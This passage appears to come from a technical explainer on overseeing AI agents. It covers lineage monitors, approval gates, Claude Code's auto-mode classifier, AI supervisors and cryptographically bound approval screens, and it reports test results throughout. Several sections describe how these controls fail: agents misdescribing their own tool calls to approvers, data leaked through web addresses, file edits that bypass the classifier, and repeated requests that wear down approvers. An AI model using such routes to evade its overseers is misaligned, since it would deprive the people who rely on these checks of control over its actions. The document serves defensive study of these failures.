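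When the agent writes a new file, the monitor applies this rule, in which L means an item's lineage:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

A new file's lineage includes at least the lineage of everything the agent used to write it. The agent wrote `report.csv` from raw invoice rows, so those rows are part of the file's lineage. If the agent then copied `report.csv` to `summary-final.csv`, the rows would be part of the copy's lineage too, regardless of its name.

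The rule is deliberately cautious so that the monitor doesn't lose track of a sensitive input, even though some inputs may not have ended up in the new file. But the rule alone can't distinguish the forbidden file from the permitted one, because a legitimate summary also comes from the raw rows. The user's policy therefore also specifies which transformations are allowed, such as adding up the rows but not copying them, and the monitor considers how the agent produced the file.

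Before an important action, the monitor works out the action's effect and gives one of three verdicts:

- Unknown, if the lineage record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- Violation, if the record is complete enough and the effect would break the user's policy.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

Sending `report.csv` is a violation. If the agent had created the file with a tool that the monitor couldn't observe, the verdict would be unknown. A system with only two verdicts would have to either allow the agent to send the file or report a violation without evidence in the record.

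### How well the monitor worked

The ledger can supply information to either an approval screen or an automatic gate that blocks both violations and unknowns. Hossain and colleagues evaluated the monitor and the gate on tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and tested the approval screen separately with people.

The first test gave the monitor 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's policy. It detected 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. The detection rate was 95.0% for local violations and 86.2% for cumulative ones. The gate also blocks unknowns, so it would have stopped 113 of the 120. At 120 matching points where the action was legitimate, the monitor raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

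Hossain and colleagues then ran two small language models as agents. Each model's legitimate and malicious tasks ran once with every action approved and once with the gate on:

| Model | Gate | Legitimate tasks completed | Malicious runs with an unsafe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 104 of 120 | 52 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 100 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 110 of 120 | 58 of 120 |
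| Qwen3-8B | On | 106 of 120 | 7 of 120 |

For both models, the gate prevented most of the harm but also kept four legitimate tasks from being completed. It added a median of only 24 milliseconds per check because it made no extra calls to a language model.

To find out which parts of the monitor mattered, they removed them one at a time, and in another test they withheld some of the events that the monitor normally records. The results are for the Llama agent:

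| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | Malicious runs with an unsafe effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 6 of 120 |
| Without lineage links | 48 of 80 | 18 of 120 |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 31 of 120 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 of 80 | 27 of 120 |
| With some events missing | 51 of 80 | 8 of 120 |

Without the user's policy, the monitor could give only generic warnings about sensitive actions. It missed most of the cumulative violations, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A company therefore needs a record of what the user asked for, as well as a list of dangerous tools.

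Missing events reduced safety less than the lower detection rate might suggest, because the gate also blocked actions it couldn't evaluate. However, the completion rate for legitimate work fell to 76.7%, from 83.3% when the record was complete. This matters in practice because many tools don't report everything they do.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a narrow test. Both models have only about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models, which may resist planted instructions better or find routes that the monitor doesn't cover. The test used 24 attack templates, repeated with different random seeds, and the 120 violations in the detection test were scripted variants of the same 24 templates. A fixed set of attacks designed to evade the monitor reduced detection of cumulative violations to 60 of 80. An attacker who could keep adjusting to the monitor might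 reduce it further.

Half of the cases in the detection test were violations, which is far more than a real company would see. Suppose 1% of 10,000 actions are violations and the monitor's error rates stay the same. The monitor would catch about 89 of the 100 violations but also raise about 410 false alerts, so roughly four out of five alerts would be false.

### The refund total and the partner's notices

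For the account closure, the runtime could add these lines to the approval screen:

```
Refunds:        $14,880 to 1,240 customers
Already spent:  $0, with $0 pending
Task budget:    $5,000
Over budget:    $9,880
Data sent out:  1,240 notices to the partner, contents not checked
```

The last line corresponds to an "unknown" verdict. The support system, not the agent, writes the notices, so the runtime has no record of which customer data goes into them. The partner may be an approved recipient, but the notices could contain email addresses or credit balances that the company never agreed to share. Someone should look at a sample notice before approving the closure.

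The runtime should compare the full $14,880 with the budget before it closes any accounts. If it checked only as each refund went out, it would stop after 416 refunds of $12. If the accounts were already closed by then, 824 customers would have lost both their accounts and their credit. Leaving out the 38 paying customers would reduce the total to about $14,424, still nearly three times the budget. The manager would have to approve a larger budget or close fewer accounts.

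## Deciding which actions a person must approve

For the account closure, the runtime now has a count of the effects, a list of what nobody could restore, what the key can access, and the amount over budget. The gate must use these to choose whether to run the call, block it, or send it to a person for approval. If it sends every call, people stop reading the requests, but if it sends too few, nobody will notice the 38 paying customers until their files are gone.

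### What the gate has to combine

Impact and reversibility together determine how much harm would remain if the action were a mistake. Deleting 4,960 backed-up files may do the company less harm than deleting ten files with no backup.

Uncertainty includes the chance that the action is wrong and any effects the preview couldn't determine. Credential scope matters most when the preview fails. If the count of matching accounts timed out, only the key's scope limits how many accounts the call could close, so the gate should use the worst case, which is 52,000 accounts with the current key or 1,240 with the narrower one.

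A simple gate could apply these in order:

1. Block the call if it breaks a fixed limit or if its target is unknown.
2. Run the call if the preview is complete and any change is small and restorable.
3. Ask a person about everything else.

### Rules, tiers and model-based reviewers

Fixed rules suit the first step. A rule such as "no refund above $500" gives the same result every time, and a misled agent can't override it by arguing for an exception. However, the people who write the rules have to foresee each way an agent could cause the harm they want to prevent.

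Tiers group actions by how much oversight they need. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three:

| Tier | Which actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent acts |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent acts and an operator knows about it |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | A person has to agree first |

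The company writes the tiers as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. An automated filter removes requests that break policy, so reviewers spend their time on ambiguous ones. AWS also recommends a time limit on each request. When the limit passes, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, which for a deletion is not to delete.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a similar policy for their reversibility classes. An agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it notifies someone afterwards. It should ask before taking an R2 action, unless the action fits a pre-approved budget, and before taking any R3 action. It should never take an R4 action on its own authority.

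Both schemes require approval for anything irreversible, however trivial. A company that followed either scheme literally would ask someone to approve every "thanks, we've received your message" email.

A model-based reviewer can separate such cases by reading the action in context. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines such a reviewer with fixed labels. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is labelled "always", but scrolls a page without asking because scrolling is labelled "never". Clicking a button is labelled "maybe" because it might open a menu or place an order, so a language model reads the proposed click and decides whether the user has to approve it. This limits the model's mistakes to the "maybe" actions, but an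 action wrongly labelled "never" would run without review by the model or the user.

### When asking is worth the cost

None of these schemes shows where to draw the line between running an action and asking about it. A simple calculation can help. It needs four numbers:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- L, the loss left after any recovery
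- c, the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay

If the action runs without approval, the expected loss is p × L. If the gate asks first, the company pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses a mistake:

expected cost of asking = c + p × (1 − d) × L

Asking is cheaper when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > c

Suppose the support agent wants to merge two accounts that seem to belong to the same customer. In 2% of such merges, the accounts belong to different people, who can then see each other's files. An administrator can separate the accounts again, but the company estimates the remaining loss at $2,500 per wrong merge. A review takes ten minutes and costs $10.

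A careful reviewer might catch 60% of the wrong merges, and a weak one 13.6%. The lower figure is the share of planted dangerous commands that paid testers refused, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| | Catches 60% | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of merging without asking | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Expected cost of asking first | $30.00 | $53.20 |

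Asking the careful reviewer saves $20 per merge, but asking the weak one costs $3.20 more than not asking, because the company pays for a review that rarely changes the outcome.

The company still shouldn't let the merges run without approval, since each one loses $50 on average. If a correct merge saves only $5 of work, the company should block the agent from merging accounts and have it report possible duplicates instead. It could also improve the approval screen, because asking becomes worthwhile once the reviewer catches more than 20% of the mistakes (c divided by p × L).

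The rule leaves out the possibility that a reviewer will refuse correct actions, and that each new kind of prompt will make people less attentive to the others. Because it uses expected values, it also gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million the same weight as a certain loss of $1,000. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should block the action with a fixed rule, regardless of the expected value.

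### When to check during a long task

The calculation above treats each action separately, but mistakes can spread through a task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets ten steps in a row right about 60% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models how often a user should check an agent's work in tasks like this.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, participants typically went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds up the expected time for checking and for this recovery work. Checking more often takes time even when nothing is wrong, but it leaves fewer steps to search and redo after an error. An algorithm works backwards from the final step to find the checkpoints that minimise the total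 expected time.

In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and each later step right 85% to 90% of the time. The resulting schedule has checks close together near the start and no check between the last two steps.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that edited images, filled a shopping cart and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The study didn't compare the schedule with checking every step.

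The model measures a mistake by the time it takes to repair, so it assumes that redoing the steps repairs the damage, which is reasonable for a shopping cart but not for an email that has already gone to 1,240 customers. It also assumes that a check always reveals an error (d = 1 in the decision rule), but participants in the study of eight people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Such a schedule is therefore useful for reversible work, but the gate should still stop the agent before each irreversible step that meets the decision rule.

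### Replaying a gate on 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility-based gate to 2,158 recorded agent runs to see how often it would interrupt people and whether it would stop attacks. The runs came from the public benchmarks AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. All of them used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as the agent.

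Once the agent has read any data during the session, the gate requires a person's approval for every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi compared this gate with a read/write rule, which requires approval for changes but not for reads, and with a rule that requires approval only for severe actions.

The recordings included 1,209 ordinary runs and 949 with planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

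| Gate | Approval requests in ordinary runs | Attack actions stopped for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Read/write rule | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Session-aware gate | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| Session-aware gate, web visits treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 of 29 |

The session-aware gate stopped 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more approval requests. But all 11 depend on how the gate classifies web visits. To read a web page, the agent sends the page's address to the site, and an attacker can get the agent to put private data in that address. The session-aware gate therefore treats a visit to an unapproved site as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads, the gate did no better than the read/write rule.

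The replay shows where the gate would have paused the agent, but not whether this would have prevented harm. No person was there to approve or refuse, and a refused agent might have tried another route. The count also excludes the 18 successful attacks with no clearly linked action.

The gate also requested approval often. Of 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request. Requiring approval only for severe actions would have raised that number to 312, but it would have stopped fewer than a third of the attack actions.

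### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic reduces the number of prompts a person must answer by letting a model handle most of them. It released this feature, auto mode for Claude Code, as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode was the starting mode on every plan by version 2.1.283.

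Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for a tool call:

- Reads and searches run without review, as do calls that match a user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any code.
- File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect them later through version control.
- Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow the action.

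The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. AWS instead advises including the agent's reasoning in a review request, but a human reviewer may be as easy to persuade as the classifier.

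Without the results, the classifier can't determine whether an agent looked up a name or made it up, for example when the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job. By August, Anthropic had started to supply some facts about the system directly. The classifier now receives the project's current Git status before a command that could discard unsaved work. For code uploads, it receives information on whether the destination is public or private.

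The classifier works in two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions allowed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
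| Data leaks allowed, in 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask, as in an automated job. A person therefore usually hears about an action only after the agent has been blocked several times, and never hears about a dangerous action the classifier allowed.

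Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. In tests for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode denied some calls when the instruction behind them was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but allowed every call when the same instruction was in the user's message.

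A requested command can be a problem if the user doesn't know what it does. The software developer Willison (2026) gives the example of a package whose instructions tell an agent to fetch some model files before running its tests. The program that fetches the files is malicious and sends the user's data away. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Running the command on an isolated copy, as Caper does, might at least show the program trying to contact an outside address.

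### Why an independent test found more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for work on software systems. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves out which targets the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. Agents working on these requests took 253 actions that changed something.

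Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), compared with 17% in Anthropic's test. The gap has two main causes.

Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. An agent that can't find the usual command for deleting a resource may edit the file that records the resource instead, with much the same effect. In clean-up tasks, where this was common, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have stopped.

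The results also differ because the two studies used different cases. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed in Ji and colleagues' study, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues wrote their requests to be ambiguous about permission, which Anthropic had already found was the hardest thing for the classifier to judge. Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work, where most actions are plainly fine. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't think the results contradict each other.

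Neither miss rate applies to every company. A manager who asks an agent to "tidy up" old accounts is making a request much like those in AmPermBench, so the higher rate is more relevant in that case. However, the test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate on artificial attacks developed with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

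A weak automated reviewer can still be worth using because it is cheap. If it catches only 19% of wrong account merges and each check costs 5 cents, the expected saving per check is 0.02 × 0.19 × $2,500, or $9.50. A person with the same catch rate, at $10 per review, would cost slightly more than they saved. But false alarms could cancel the automated reviewer's saving. At the 31.9% false-alarm rate in AmPermBench, it would block nearly a third of correct merges.

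### AI supervisors before irreversible actions

A supervisor can propose a better action as well as allow or block one. Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in *ReplayRCA*, using the simulated back office of an online shop where agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. A second model saw the run so far and the pending action before each refund, order cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was finished. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it.

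Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state just before the replaced action. They let the original agent continue five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own, and took the difference in success rates as the supervisor's effect. The test used 62 runs that had been heading for failure and 25 heading for success, and the supervisors didn't know which was which.

| Supervisor | Gain in success on failing runs | Successful runs interrupted |
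|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but on average they rescued fewer than half. They found it easier to recognise a problem than to choose an action that would fix it. Their unnecessary interruptions did no measurable harm, since the agent usually completed the task anyway.

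A model may be better at explaining failures than at preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the whole run afterwards and knew that it had failed, its proposed correction raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised live. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document or order. The agent could then repeat its mistake later, when the supervisor had no intervention left. A company choosing a supervisor should therefore test it on runs in progress.

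The supervisor had to make an average of 17 decisions in each of these runs, far too many for a person to review attentively. The results suggest that a fairly small model could do the first review and refer doubtful cases to a person. But the experiment didn't test that arrangement, because the supervisors had nobody to ask. It also covered only one simulated business and used small models as the agents, and 71% of the runs were failures, probably a much higher share than in normal use.

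### The decision on the account closure

For the account closure, suppose the company puts the chance that the request is wrong at 50% because of the 38 paying customers, and values the loss at $8,000, mainly for those customers' files. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of mistakes would save an expected $544 (0.5 × 0.136 × $8,000), so the gate should clearly require approval, even if the review takes the manager an hour.

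```
Decision:      ask the manager
Because:       4,960 files could not be restored
               38 accounts belong to paying customers
               refunds are $9,880 over the task budget
               effects on the partner are not determined
If no answer:  do not run
```

The gate should treat the budget separately from the other reasons. The manager can accept the loss of the files by approving the closure, but that approval shouldn't also override a spending limit she may not have noticed. The call should stay blocked until she raises the budget or the agent submits a smaller request.

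## Building the approval screen and tying it to the action that runs

Even when the gate requires the manager's approval, the screen may misdescribe the closure, or the runtime may carry out something other than what she approved. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if an agent under an attacker's control cannot produce the approval, and if the approval commits to exactly the action that runs, which is called binding.

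### Why the agent shouldn't write the screen

In many products the agent also describes its own tool call, so an approver who relies on the description may agree to something other than the action the runtime executes.

Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds an outside address as a second recipient and leaves it out of its description. The researchers tested 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description, but all 15 refused when they saw a screen that separate software had written from the actual call, with both recipients listed.

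Software that the agent can't alter should therefore generate the approval screen from the same stored call that it will later execute. The screen will still include some of the agent's words, because they are part of the call. In the account closure, for example, the `reason` argument is "Close 1,240 inactive trial accounts". The runtime has to label that text as the agent's and show its own count separately.

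Different actions also have to look different on the screen. In a test of an MCP feature that lets a server put questions to the user, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests. (MCP's specification already directs developers to a different method for sensitive questions.)

### How Agent Step-Up works

Kodathala and colleagues published the design of their approval system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), in October 2026 and used it as the standard of comparison in their tests. A "step-up" is an extra check that a bank or website requires for a risky transaction. Most of ASU's parts already existed in other designs, including one from Microsoft.

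ASU puts the part of the runtime that checks and executes calls, called the gateway, on a different machine from the agent. For the account closure, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway, with an explanation if it wants to add one.
2. The gateway normalizes the call, which means rewriting it in a standard form.
3. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the normalized call.
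4. It checks its policy. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only an approval number.
5. The manager opens the approval page on her phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows the stored call.
6. She approves, and her phone signs a message that contains the digest.
7. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
8. The agent returns with the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. If the agent sends different arguments this time, nothing runs.

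The gateway normalizes actions because people and programs can write the same action in several ways. For example, an email address means the same thing with or without capital letters, and a file can have both a long path and a short one. The gateway converts each to a single form so that the same action always has the same digest. It also rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list, and allows at most one amount and one currency per call.

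The digest comes from SHA-256, a standard function that turns text of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one digit in one account number produces a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The gateway can therefore compare two digests instead of two lists of 1,240 accounts. In simplified form, the phone signs this challenge:

```
digest    = SHA-256(normalized call)
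challenge = SHA-256(digest, approval number,
                    random number, standing grant)
```

The approval number and the random number stop anyone from using the signature for another request. The last item is empty unless the manager also approves a standing grant, in which case her signature covers the grant's limits too.

The phone signs with a passkey, a private key that it uses only after she unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

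The approval page follows fixed rules. Its title names every recipient, account, web address and file path that the call would affect, and it flags recipients the user hasn't dealt with before. It shows amounts and other values exactly as the gateway will use them, makes hidden characters visible, and shortens very long values with a warning and a button to expand them. Text from the call is kept separate from the page's own labels. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

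These rules make the page describe the call accurately, but the call may contain little about its consequences. ASU records the tool, the type of effect, the arguments and the targets. It has no field for the 4,960 files that closing the accounts would delete, so the company would have to add the results of its preview to the page and to the record the manager signs.

Kodathala and colleagues also checked the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. Tamarin confirmed that a call runs at most once per approval, and that it runs only if the user approved that call. The second proof depends on three assumptions:

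- The user decides from the trusted part of the page and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the user can register the first passkey in their name.
- The page shows the same call that it asks the phone to sign.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The last one is necessary because the phone signs the challenge without displaying what it means. An attacker who took over the gateway's page could show the manager one action and get her signature for another.

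### What the tests found

The clearest result came from testing binding with four kinds of scripted attack that misuse an approval after the user has given it, for example by changing the action or using the approval twice. All of the attacks succeeded when the approval was tied only to a session or a run, and none succeeded against ASU. ASU's design nearly guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

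The trusted page helped against an agent that lies about its action, but only if the approver relied on the page. The test used 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction. In each, the agent claimed to be doing the task while requesting the attacker's action. With a simulated approver that compared the request with the task, 54% of the attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the screen and 3% when the gateway wrote it. The policy allowed the actions in that 3% without asking for approval.

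A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. For that approver, the trusted page made no difference, and 54% of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

The tests with language models were less artificial, since some products already use models as approvers. The researchers tested 15 models, the newest from nine vendors, on 23 attacks and 11 legitimate requests that had something unusual about them, such as a large amount.

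| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless near misses refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The trusted page | 98% | 16% |

Individual models caught 13% to 52% of the attacks when judging from the agent's description and 90% to 100% when judging from the trusted page. They did worst when the attacker had replaced a value with a plausible one, catching 88% of those cases even with the trusted page.

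The 16% probably overstates how often approvers would refuse harmless requests in real use. The test messages contained text such as "report placeholder" instead of real content, and the trusted page showed this text while the agent's description didn't. Approvers gave the placeholder as a reason in 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, and without those the rate would be about 2%. Still, these refusals show a drawback of displaying more, because each extra detail is another thing an approver may misunderstand and object to.

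The agent's explanation did no measurable harm with these models, as removing it from the trusted page changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. Putting the explanation in a closed box is a reasonable compromise, because it can help an approver spot an honest misunderstanding.

The phone made no measurable difference in these tests. Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version that showed the same trusted page on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. Its results matched ASU's in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and the other three differed only because ASU offered standing grants. However, the attacker never controlled the machine's display, so the phone could not have helped. The phone would matter if an attacker took over the whole machine, or if the company later had to prove to an outsider what the manager had approved.

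ASU was weakest when the agent sent many requests to get one approved. It limits how many requests can be waiting for approval and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits on, a simulated approver still eventually approved a harmful request 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 100% without them.

None of these tests involved people, and the results for simulated approvers again depend partly on the error rates the researchers chose. The language model results are good evidence about automated reviewers, but they can't show how often a manager would notice an extra recipient.

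### How current runtimes handle binding

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes that developers use to build agents. They ran nine of them with a stand-in for the language model and reviewed the tenth by reading its code. They were able to measure binding for eight approval mechanisms:

| Result | Approval mechanism |
|---|---|
| Passed | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, MCP's Python library |
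| Partial | Google ADK |
| Failed | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before each tool call |

OpenAI's runtime ties each approval to the exact arguments and won't resume if they have changed. Google's runtime rejected altered approvals sent through its normal interface but didn't protect against someone who could edit its stored sessions. In the four runtimes that failed, the action could change between approval and execution. The researchers rated CrewAI's problem low severity.

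Many mechanisms also accepted the same approval more than once. In five cases, restoring a paused run to an earlier state let the action execute again under the same approval.

None of the seven mechanisms tested for a limit on waiting requests had one, and five runtimes let a single model turn create 20 requests. As far as the researchers could tell from the runtimes' interfaces, no runtime produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

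These results apply to the approval features as supplied. A developer can add the missing checks, and new releases may behave differently. The audit doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, which are among the most widely used coding agents.

### Payment law's precedent for binding

European banks have had to solve a similar problem for online payments. A customer may approve a payment of 50 euros to a shop, only for a criminal to use the same approval to send 5,000 euros elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) deals with this through a requirement called dynamic linking. When a bank applies its strong security checks to a remote payment:

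- The payer must learn the amount and the payee.
- The resulting authentication code must be specific to both.
- Any change to either must invalidate the code.
- The bank must accept the code only once.

The regulation also requires banks to protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Without that protection, a code could match the real payment while the payer saw a false amount.

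A request to refund 1,240 customers resembles what the regulation calls a batch of payments. The code for a batch must be specific to the total and to the payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked how this could work for a file with thousands of bank account numbers. The European Banking Authority (EBA) answered in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that the bank must link the code to every payee, and that adding, changing or deleting any account number must invalidate the code.

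A digest makes this practical because it can cover a list of any length. For an agent's refunds, the digest should also cover each customer's amount. As worded, the regulation's batch rule covers only the total and the payees, so someone could move $10 from one refund to another without changing either.

The manager can't read 1,240 names on a phone, so ASU's rule of listing every recipient in the title is impractical here. A second answer, EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, offers a workable standard, which is that the payer should be able to check the full list. The approval screen can therefore show a total with a link to the list, provided that the runtime itself points out the exceptions, since the manager is unlikely to find 38 paying customers by scrolling.

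An agent's action can do harm through details other than the amount and payee, even though those two are enough to identify most payments. Kodathala and colleagues tested a screen that showed only the amount and payee. With a simulated approver who read the main fields, 20% of attacks succeeded on that screen, compared with 6% on a screen that showed the whole call.

The EU is replacing the directive behind this regulation. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that Parliament had provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026 and most new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

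### Sending the request to another device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, is a standard way to request approval on another device. "Backchannel" means that the program contacts the login service directly instead of sending the user there through a browser. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out the steps:

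1. A program sends the login service a request that identifies the user.
2. The service immediately returns a number for the request.
3. The service contacts the user's phone or other device, where the user logs in and gives or refuses consent.
4. If the user consents, the program receives an access token. It can ask repeatedly whether the token is ready, wait for a notice, or have the service send the token.

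The request can include a "binding message", a short text or code that appears on both devices so the user can tell that the two belong to the same request. Despite its name, it doesn't provide binding in the sense of this section. Auth0, a company that provides login services, limits the message to 64 characters, according to its *User authorization with CIBA*. That leaves room for a title but not for everything the manager needs to know about the closure.

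The details of the action have to be sent separately. According to its *Asynchronous authorization*, Auth0 combines CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests, a structured format that can specify a single account or payment.

IBM describes a scheme it built with Auth0 and Yubico, maker of the YubiKey physical security key. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it needs approval. If it does, Auth0 sends the responsible person a CIBA request with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, that person also has to tap their YubiKey, which an agent can't do.

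This is the companies' own account and contains no test results. The tap is good evidence that a person was present, but it is evidence of approval for this particular transfer only if the resulting record covers the transfer's details. Kodathala and colleagues point out that CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests produces a bearer token, which anyone holding it can use, rather than the user's signature on the details. The details also come from the system that makes the request, so if an agent can write them, the approver will see the agent's version even on a very secure device.

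In *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for approval*, Gervais (2026) argues that biometric checks, such as face scans, must both show that a human is present and link a deliberate approval to a specific action.

Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two newer products that differ in what presents the action to the approver. Hypr's gateway holds the company's credentials and sends sensitive requests to a supervisor, who approves them with a passkey. With Proof's system, the agent presents the action to the user, and a protected key then signs the terms the user approved. The business that receives the request can verify those terms, which should reveal any change made after approval, but the user still relies on the agent to present the action accurately.

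### When an approval should lapse

An approval screen has two time limits, one on how long the manager has to answer and one on how long her answer remains valid. Auth0 allows at most 300 seconds for a CIBA request, which suits a single payment but not a list of accounts that takes an hour to review. For the closure, the manager could review the list first and receive the request on her phone when she is ready to decide.

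An approval should expire soon after the person gives it. The UT Austin slides use a limit of 15 minutes. Tsipursky similarly recommends in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that an approval for one payment shouldn't cover a later one just because the user is still logged in.

A time limit isn't enough by itself, though. Suppose the manager approves the closure at 11:55 p.m. At midnight, the support system updates its inactivity records, and another 70 accounts reach 90 days without a login. When the runtime executes the call at 12:01 a.m., the six-minute-old approval is still valid, but the filter now matches 1,310 accounts.

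A digest of the original call wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the call contains only a filter, and the filter's text hasn't changed. The digest would match, and the runtime would then close 70 accounts that nobody had reviewed. The runtime therefore has to replace the filter with a fixed list of account numbers before it shows the screen, and include that list in the digest.

It should also check just before execution that the facts behind the decision still hold. For the closure, it would rerun the filter and compare the resulting accounts with the approved list. Comparing only the counts isn't enough, because if one customer logs in and another becomes inactive, the total is still 1,240.

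If the lists differ, the approval should lapse and the runtime should prepare a new request. With a fixed list, the runtime could close the original 1,240 and ignore the other 70, but the difference shows that the manager decided on outdated information. Customers on the original list may also have returned. The slides follow the same rule that an old approval does not cover a new situation.

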